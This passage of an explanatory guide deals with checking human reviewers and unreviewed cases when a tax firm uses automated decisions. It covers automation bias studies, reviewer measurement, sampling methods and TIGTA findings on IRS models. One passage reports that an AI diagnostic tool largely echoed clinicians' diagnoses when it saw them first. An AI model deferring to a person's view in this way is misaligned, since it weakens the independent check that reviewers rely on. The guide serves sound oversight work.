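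A missing purchase price is an extreme case of shared difficulty, since no model in the cascade knows the price. Contested law causes a different problem. Fanconi and van der Schaar assume that every answer is unambiguously right or wrong, and that the person at the end of the cascade supplies the right one. A specialist can't do that when the courts disagree on the question.

Cascades therefore belong in the fourth step of the routing order, just before the generalist. Suppose a larger model costs $1 a case and reduces the error rate on routine cases from 1 percent to 0.6 percent. On a large routine case it avoids $20 of expected losses, so using it on all 1,000 such cases saves $19,000 after its own cost and brings the year's total down from $444,400 to $425,400. On a small routine case it avoids only 80 cents, less than its $1 cost. For the 1,000 cases with a missing fact or a contested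 question, the firm would pay another $1,000 and still have to ask the client or the specialist.

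## Check the reviewers and the cases nobody reviewed

The cost comparison for the invented caseload assumed that the firm knows how often its reviewers leave a case wrong and how often its system errs in routine cases. A firm has to measure both rates because its ordinary records don't show them. A reviewer's approval doesn't prove that the decision was right, and nobody looks for errors in cases that take effect without review.

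### Whether review corrects errors

A reviewer can leave an error in place or turn a correct decision into a wrong one, and h includes both. Suppose 100 escalated cases contain 25 errors. The reviewers correct 20 of them but make 3 of the 75 correct decisions wrong, so 8 cases end up wrong and h is 8 percent. A firm that left out the 3 new errors would put h at 5 percent.

To measure h, a specialist can redo a random sample of reviewed cases without seeing the system's answer or the reviewer's. One specialist may not be enough. IRS managers told TIGTA that different employees got different results when they screened the same pool of returns for issues to audit. On difficult cases, a firm should ask three people and use the majority's answer.

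An ordinary sample may contain too few errors to show how well reviewers catch them. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, gives an example with 950 routine items, 30 borderline ones and 20 defective ones. A proportional sample of 100 contains only two defects, so missing one cuts the measured detection rate from 100 to 50 percent. Sampling 40 routine items and all of the borderline and defective ones gives a steadier detection rate, but to calculate overall accuracy, the firm must weight each group's result by its share of all items. If reviewers are right on 95 percent of routine items, 80 percent of borderline ones and 75 percent of defective ones, their overall accuracy is about 94 percent, while the unweighted figure is 86 percent.

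A firm with too few real errors to test its reviewers can plant some. It takes finished returns with known answers, changes a purchase price or removes a line of income, and puts them in the queue with the real cases. The planted errors should resemble the mistakes the system makes, and the software must be unable to file the altered returns.

### Automation bias

Reviewers often trust the software they are supposed to check. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem the software didn't flag. For example, a reviewer makes the first kind of error by approving a purchase price of zero because the software entered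 it, and the second by overlooking income the software left out.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment with a very large effect. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
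|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but the most experienced radiologists still followed many wrong suggestions. The researchers invented the suggestions, so the figures don't show how often this happens with a working product.

Training people to use AI doesn't prevent the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers put errors into three of the six recommendations. Those physicians scored 73.3 percent and the others 84.9 percent, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment.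 The scores cover all six cases, so the loss on the three with wrong advice was probably about twice as large.

Other experiments found smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI's estimate. They abandoned a correct judgment after wrong advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7 percent, and corrected a wrong judgment after good advice in 29. The 7 percent is a share of all assessments, including those with good advice, so the rate among cases with wrong advice must be higher. Time pressure didn't make these mistakes more frequent, but it seemed to make them larger.

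People also reject good advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) tested members of the public and cadets at West Point, the US military academy, on identifying aircraft. Wrong advice misled 9.0 percent of the public and 3.9 percent of the cadets, but rejecting correct advice was more common in both groups. A firm that only warns its reviewers against overtrusting the software may therefore lead them to make more wrong decisions by rejecting correct advice.

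The evidence for automation bias is weaker when experts do their own jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task and no knowledge of it. The other four studies, which found no bias, all used experts on tasks that fitted their work. An accountant who signs a return may well be more careful than an online worker paid by the task.

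The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment with 2,784 people, who corrected an AI's errors less often when a correction took extra work. If a reviewer can approve a return with one click but must fill in ten fields to change it, the firm is encouraging approval. Approving a return and changing it should take about the same effort.

### Better reviews with an AI assistant

In *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments*, a study of California debt cases, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues at Stanford found that an AI assistant made reviewers faster and more accurate. A court gives a default judgment in favour of the party that sued when the other side never responds. Court staff must still check about a dozen legal requirements, often in a few minutes, and the average file runs to 55 pages.

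The researchers built an assistant on the language model GPT-4.1. It checks whether a case meets seven requirements, such as that the creditor sued in time, and quotes the passages it relied on. After 80 minutes of training, 66 law students reviewed up to 12 cases each, with ten minutes per case. The researchers randomly assigned them to work with or without the assistant, and compared 217 reviews from each group with the majority answers of three annotators.

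Average accuracy was about 88 percent without the assistant and 93 percent with it, a gain of 4.9 percentage points. Reviews with the assistant also took 25.9 percent less time. The results varied by requirement:

| Requirement | Students alone | Assistant alone | Students with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment and time limit for suing | 78% | 86% | 88% |
| Balance when the original lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 94% | 94% |
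| Sum requested matches the original complaint | 90% | 93% | 90% |

For the date of last payment, most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. Based on the published rates, the students wrongly rejected about 44 valid cases without the assistant and about 24 with it, while the defects they missed fell from three to one. Students with the assistant caught fewer defects in the debtor's address and the written-off balance, but at most two fewer for each.

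The experiment lasted only four hours, so it can't show whether people stop checking after months of good advice. The students were new to the work, and they had a checklist and more time than court staff usually get. Worledge and colleagues plan a year-long study at the court before it adopts the assistant permanently.

### Why both findings can hold

The medical experiments measured the effect of wrong advice, whereas the Stanford experiment measured the average effect of advice that was usually right. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a test with 223 health professionals in which correct AI support helped them greatly and wrong support pushed their accuracy below what they achieved unaided.

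Suppose a reviewer working alone is right 88 percent of the time. When the reviewer can see the system's answer, they are right 96 percent of the time if that answer is right, but only 50 percent of the time if it is wrong.

| System error rate (e) | Reviewer alone | Reviewer who sees the system's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 88% | 92.8% |
| 17% | 88% | 88.2% |
| 40% | 88% | 77.6% |

At a 7 percent error rate, seeing the system's answer improves reviewers' average performance, even though it does serious harm in the cases the system gets wrong. At 40 percent, it makes reviewers much worse on average. Escalation makes this overall harm more likely, because a good trigger selects cases the system often gets wrong. A firm that tests its reviewers on ordinary returns could therefore conclude that the software helps them, when it makes them worse on the returns they receive.

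How hard a recommendation is to check also matters. In the Stanford experiment, a student could compare a date with the quoted document in seconds, but finding that date unaided meant searching many pages. A radiologist reading a mammogram can check a wrong suggestion only against the image and their own judgment. A tax reviewer can check a share sale against the broker's records once they are in the file, much as the student checked dates in the debt case. A contested legal question is more like the mammogram because it depends more on the reviewer's judgment, so an AI recommendation about it deserves more caution.

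### What to send the reviewer

A reviewer needs to know why the case arrived, what to decide and where the evidence is. For two entries on the dentist's return, the referral could contain:

| Item | Share sale | Disputed deduction |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Missing fact | Contested legal question |
| Problem | No record of the purchase price; the broker has not replied | One appeals court allows the deduction, another refuses it, and neither binds this client |
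| Effect on the tax | $2,400 on the sale if the shares cost $52,000; $18,000 if they cost nothing | $6,000 less tax if the deduction is allowed |
| Source documents | The broker's statement, the client's emails and old share prices | Both rulings, with their later history, and the receipts |
| Decisions open to the reviewer | Enter a price, ask again or hold the return | Claim the deduction, disclose it, leave it out or hold the return |

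If the amount trigger fired, the referral should give the threshold and show how the software calculated the sum.

A fluent explanation is a poor substitute for the documents. According to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the answer is easier than working it out alone. The Stanford assistant therefore extracts quotes, discards any it can't find in the original file, and only then writes its explanation. A tax firm can copy this, but a genuine quote may be misleading out of context, so the reviewer should be able to open the whole document. For a contested question, the software should have to quote an authority from each side.

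The reviewer must also be able to stop the decision. Jarmak distinguishes advisory review, where the software can carry on after a recorded rejection, from effective review, where a rejection blocks the next step. An inspector can test this by having a reviewer reject a dummy return and then trying to file it.

A narrow referral saves time but, like the German filter's notes, makes reviewers more likely to miss problems elsewhere on the return. The firm should therefore have them check a few whole returns as well.

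### Whether to hide the system's answer

Asking reviewers to decide before they see the system's answer also reduces over-reliance, according to *Trusting the Tool*. But it takes longer, and reviewers have to make their first decision without the system's advice, even when that advice is good.

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested the order of human and AI diagnoses with 70 clinicians. Some saw the AI's diagnosis before giving their own, and others gave theirs first. The AI then compared its diagnosis with the clinician's.

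| Arrangement | Average score | Time per case |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 75% | Not compared |
| Clinician first, then AI | 82% | 688 seconds |
| AI first, then clinician | 85% | 631 seconds |

Neither the 3-point gap between the two orders nor the 57-second difference was statistically significant. The time difference rose to 92 seconds when the researchers left out six clinicians who hadn't followed the instructions. But clinicians who saw the AI's answer first did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps.

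This doesn't settle the question for escalated cases, because the researchers didn't plant wrong advice and the AI alone scored about as well as the clinicians who used it. A sensible rule is to show reviewers the system's answer where it is usually right and hide it where the error rate, e, is high. With the invented figures above, the rule switches from showing the answer to hiding it at an error rate of about 17 percent.

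An extra 92 seconds is about 15 percent of the review time, or $15 on a $100 review. If hiding the answer cuts h by 2 percentage points, it pays for itself when L exceeds $750. The firm should hide only the conclusion, because the reviewer still needs the documents, the missing fact and the authorities on each side.

The software should also record its answer before it sees the reviewer's, because it may otherwise just repeat the reviewer's opinion. In a sample of 58 cases, Everett and colleagues found that the AI's list contained all three of the clinician's diagnoses in 48 percent of cases when the clinician went first, but in only 3 percent when the AI did.

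According to TIGTA, the IRS already uses a model to score the returns of corporations with $10 million to $250 million in assets without giving the scores to the employees who then assess those returns.

Another option is to show the answer with a warning. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians used ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, three of them with wrong advice. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings from three other models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher, although the true gain could plausibly be from 1.4 to 13.9 points. The trial tested both signals together, so we can't tell which one helped. The traffic light would fail if all the models made the same mistake.

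### Errors in the cases that weren't escalated

Reviewed cases are a poor guide to the others because the triggers chose them for being unusual. In the invented caseload, the facts and contested-law triggers sent 1,000 of 10,000 cases to a person. The system got 40 percent of the cases with a missing fact wrong (240 of 600). The 9,000 unreviewed cases contain 90 errors, but the firm would expect 3,600 if it applied that rate to them, and none if it counted only the errors it had seen there.

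The same bias can hide a rise in errors over time. Suppose the system starts to misread a new wage form and its error rate in routine cases rises from 1 to 5 percent. Neither trigger fires, so the reviewed cases look the same as before while the unreviewed errors rise from 90 to 450. Retraining the system on reviewed cases won't help, because they contain no examples of the new mistake.

Complaints fill only part of the gap, since few people report an error that they haven't noticed or that favours them.

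A random sample corrects the bias because every unreviewed case has the same chance of selection, however safe the system rated it. German law requires tax authorities to select some returns at random. Reviewers should receive the sampled cases in their ordinary queue, without a label, so that they treat these cases with the usual care.

A random sample can reveal serious errors. Worledge and colleagues checked 100 randomly chosen default judgments from one court against the legal requirements, and four had major defects that should have prevented any judgment. That result is consistent with a true rate of about 1 to 10 percent, but even 1 percent would affect many people when a court grants thousands of judgments a year.

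### What a clean sample proves

If a sample contains no errors, the system's error rate can still be above zero. Suppose the firm checks 300 random cases and finds nothing wrong. If the true error rate were 1 percent, each case would have a 99 percent chance of being right, and the chance of 300 right answers in a row would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

Even if the error rate were 1 percent, a sample this size would contain no errors about 5 percent of the time. Statisticians say that a clean sample lets the firm be 95 percent confident that the rate is below about 1 percent. For a clean sample of another size, dividing 3 by the number of cases checked gives the approximate upper limit.

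| Cases checked, no errors found | Highest plausible error rate | Errors this allows in 9,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 266 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 90 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 27 |

If the sample of 300 contains one error, the upper limit rises to about 1.6 percent.

These limits hold only if the people checking the sample find every error. If they find only 80 percent, the limit for 300 clean cases rises from 1 to about 1.25 percent. The limit also applies to the caseload as a whole, not to each part of it. If the sample includes only 15 share sales, all correct, the error rate for share sales could still be as high as 18 percent.

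### Sample large amounts separately

A random sample is likely to miss rare, expensive errors. The 9,000 unreviewed cases consist of 8,000 with $200 at stake and 1,000 with $5,000 at stake. The system got ten of the $5,000 cases wrong. A random sample of 300 would include about 33 of the $5,000 cases and have a 29 percent chance of catching at least one of the ten errors.

Auditors solve this problem by giving each dollar, instead of each case, an equal chance of selection. The 9,000 cases have $6.6 million at stake, so making 300 selections means selecting one dollar in every 22,000. The software puts the cases in random order, counts through their dollars from a random starting point, and picks the case that contains each 22,000th dollar. On average it picks about 227 large cases and 73 small ones, which raises the chance of catching at least one of the ten large errors to about 92 percent.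 Any case with more than $22,000 at stake is certain to be picked.

This sample can also show whether the large routine cases are worth reviewing, which the cost comparison left open. They are worth reviewing only if the system gets more than 2.5 percent of them wrong. If the firm checks 227 large cases and finds no errors, the error rate is probably below 1.3 percent, and the firm can safely stop reviewing them. If it checks only 33 and finds no errors, the rate could still be almost 9 percent.

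The firm can't read the overall error rate straight from this sample, because large cases are overrepresented. It can estimate the total loss, however. If each error costs the full amount at stake, every error found represents $22,000 of losses across the caseload. In this example, the sample would find three errors on average:

3 × $22,000 = $66,000

That equals the actual loss in the two groups, $16,000 from small cases and $50,000 from large ones.

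Weighting the sample by amount can miss income that the system left out, just as a review trigger based on amount can. The firm should therefore weight by the largest possible adjustment where it can, and also keep the ordinary random sample.

### What TIGTA found at the IRS

TIGTA's May 2025 report found that the IRS didn't always use the results of finished audits to improve three of its AI models, one for individual returns and two for business returns. The IRS trained all three on current returns. The model for individual returns estimates the correct entry for each line and sends the three most suspicious issues to an examiner, who can ignore them or add others.

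The agency had tested its models before deployment with random samples or past audit results. It lacked a sufficient process for checking afterwards whether the models worked better than the methods they replaced. It also had no specific data on the results of audits that its model for mid-sized corporations had selected.

Feedback is slow because audits are slow. For 2021 returns, the first audits began in October 2022 and the individual model made its last run in February 2023, when most audits were still open. TIGTA accepted this but suggested four ways to use the results later:

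- Stop recommending issues that consistently lead to no change in the tax.
- Teach the model to find productive issues that examiners added themselves.
- Investigate why examiners pursue different issues from those the model suggests.
- Compare productive issues with the model's output over several tax years.

The issues that examiners add are especially useful because they show what the model missed. But all four methods use only returns that somebody chose to audit, so they can't show what the IRS misses on the rest. The agency's National Research Program can, because its random audits provide a statistically valid picture of compliance. Improving the model's choices still requires ordinary audit results.

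TIGTA made three recommendations, and the IRS agreed to all of them. TIGTA's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) gives their status on March 31, 2026:

| Recommendation | IRS response in 2025 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Use audit results to monitor and refine the models | Agreed, subject to staffing and new Treasury guidance | Not completed |
| Combine several models where appropriate | Agreed, and said it had already done so | Not on the list of unfinished actions |
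| Set up a plan to measure the models' performance | Agreed, subject to staffing and new Treasury guidance | Not completed |

Staffing was a constraint. The agency's research group told GAO it had lost 63 employees who worked on AI. The measurement plan is still the most urgent of the three, since without it the IRS can't tell whether the other changes help. The plan also has to define success, because in a pilot, another IRS model found more tax per hour of audit work but led to more audits that changed nothing.

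### Warning signs

Samples take months to build up, so a firm should also watch for faster signs of trouble.

| Sign | Possible cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers approve nearly everything | They no longer check, or the trigger picks sound cases | Plant errors; if reviewers catch them, change the trigger |
| The queue keeps growing | Too many needless escalations or too few reviewers | Rank the cases, fix the weakest trigger or add staff |
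| Sums cluster just below the threshold | People know the threshold and avoid it | Sample the cases just below it and add up related ones |
| Successful appeals come mostly from unreviewed cases | The triggers miss a type of error | Find what the appeals share, add a trigger and reopen similar cases |

Whether a high approval rate is a problem depends on how often the system is wrong. If it gets 1 percent of the cases in a queue wrong, reviewers should approve about 99 percent. But if a random check shows that 25 percent are wrong, reviewers who approve 99 percent are missing almost all the errors. In a second sample of 100 cases, Worledge and colleagues found six requests with defects serious enough to prevent a judgment, but the court had not rejected any requests because of the defects they checked.

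A growing queue harms people directly and may also raise h. Identity theft cases at the IRS took 20 months on average to resolve in 2025, delaying victims' refunds, according to Bloomberg Law's *IRS Prevents Loss of $7 Billion With Identity Theft Detection*. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) notes from earlier research that people under heavy mental load are more likely to accept automated advice without checking it. The firm should measure h in its busiest weeks as well as its quiet ones. A better trigger can shorten the queue without extra staff. The IRS said it cut the rate at which it stopped legitimate returns by 52 percent in 2024.

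A firm can check for clustering just below its review threshold by counting cases in narrow bands. Suppose the threshold is $5,000, and the firm has about 40 cases in each $250 band except the one from $4,750 to $5,000, which has 110. Some of the extra 70 may be harmless, for example if a tax credit has a maximum in that range. Others may come from clients or staff who split or trim claims to avoid review. Random checks in that band are harder to avoid than a lower threshold.

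The firm should compare the rate of successful appeals in reviewed and unreviewed cases, rather than the number, because there are usually far more unreviewed cases. For example, 20 appeals might succeed from 1,000 reviewed cases and 90 from 9,000 unreviewed ones. Most successful appeals would then come from unreviewed cases, but their rate would be 1 percent, compared with 2 percent for reviewed cases. If the rate for unreviewed cases is higher, or rises quickly, the firm should look for a shared cause, such as one form or one line of code, and then correct the same error for clients who never appealed.
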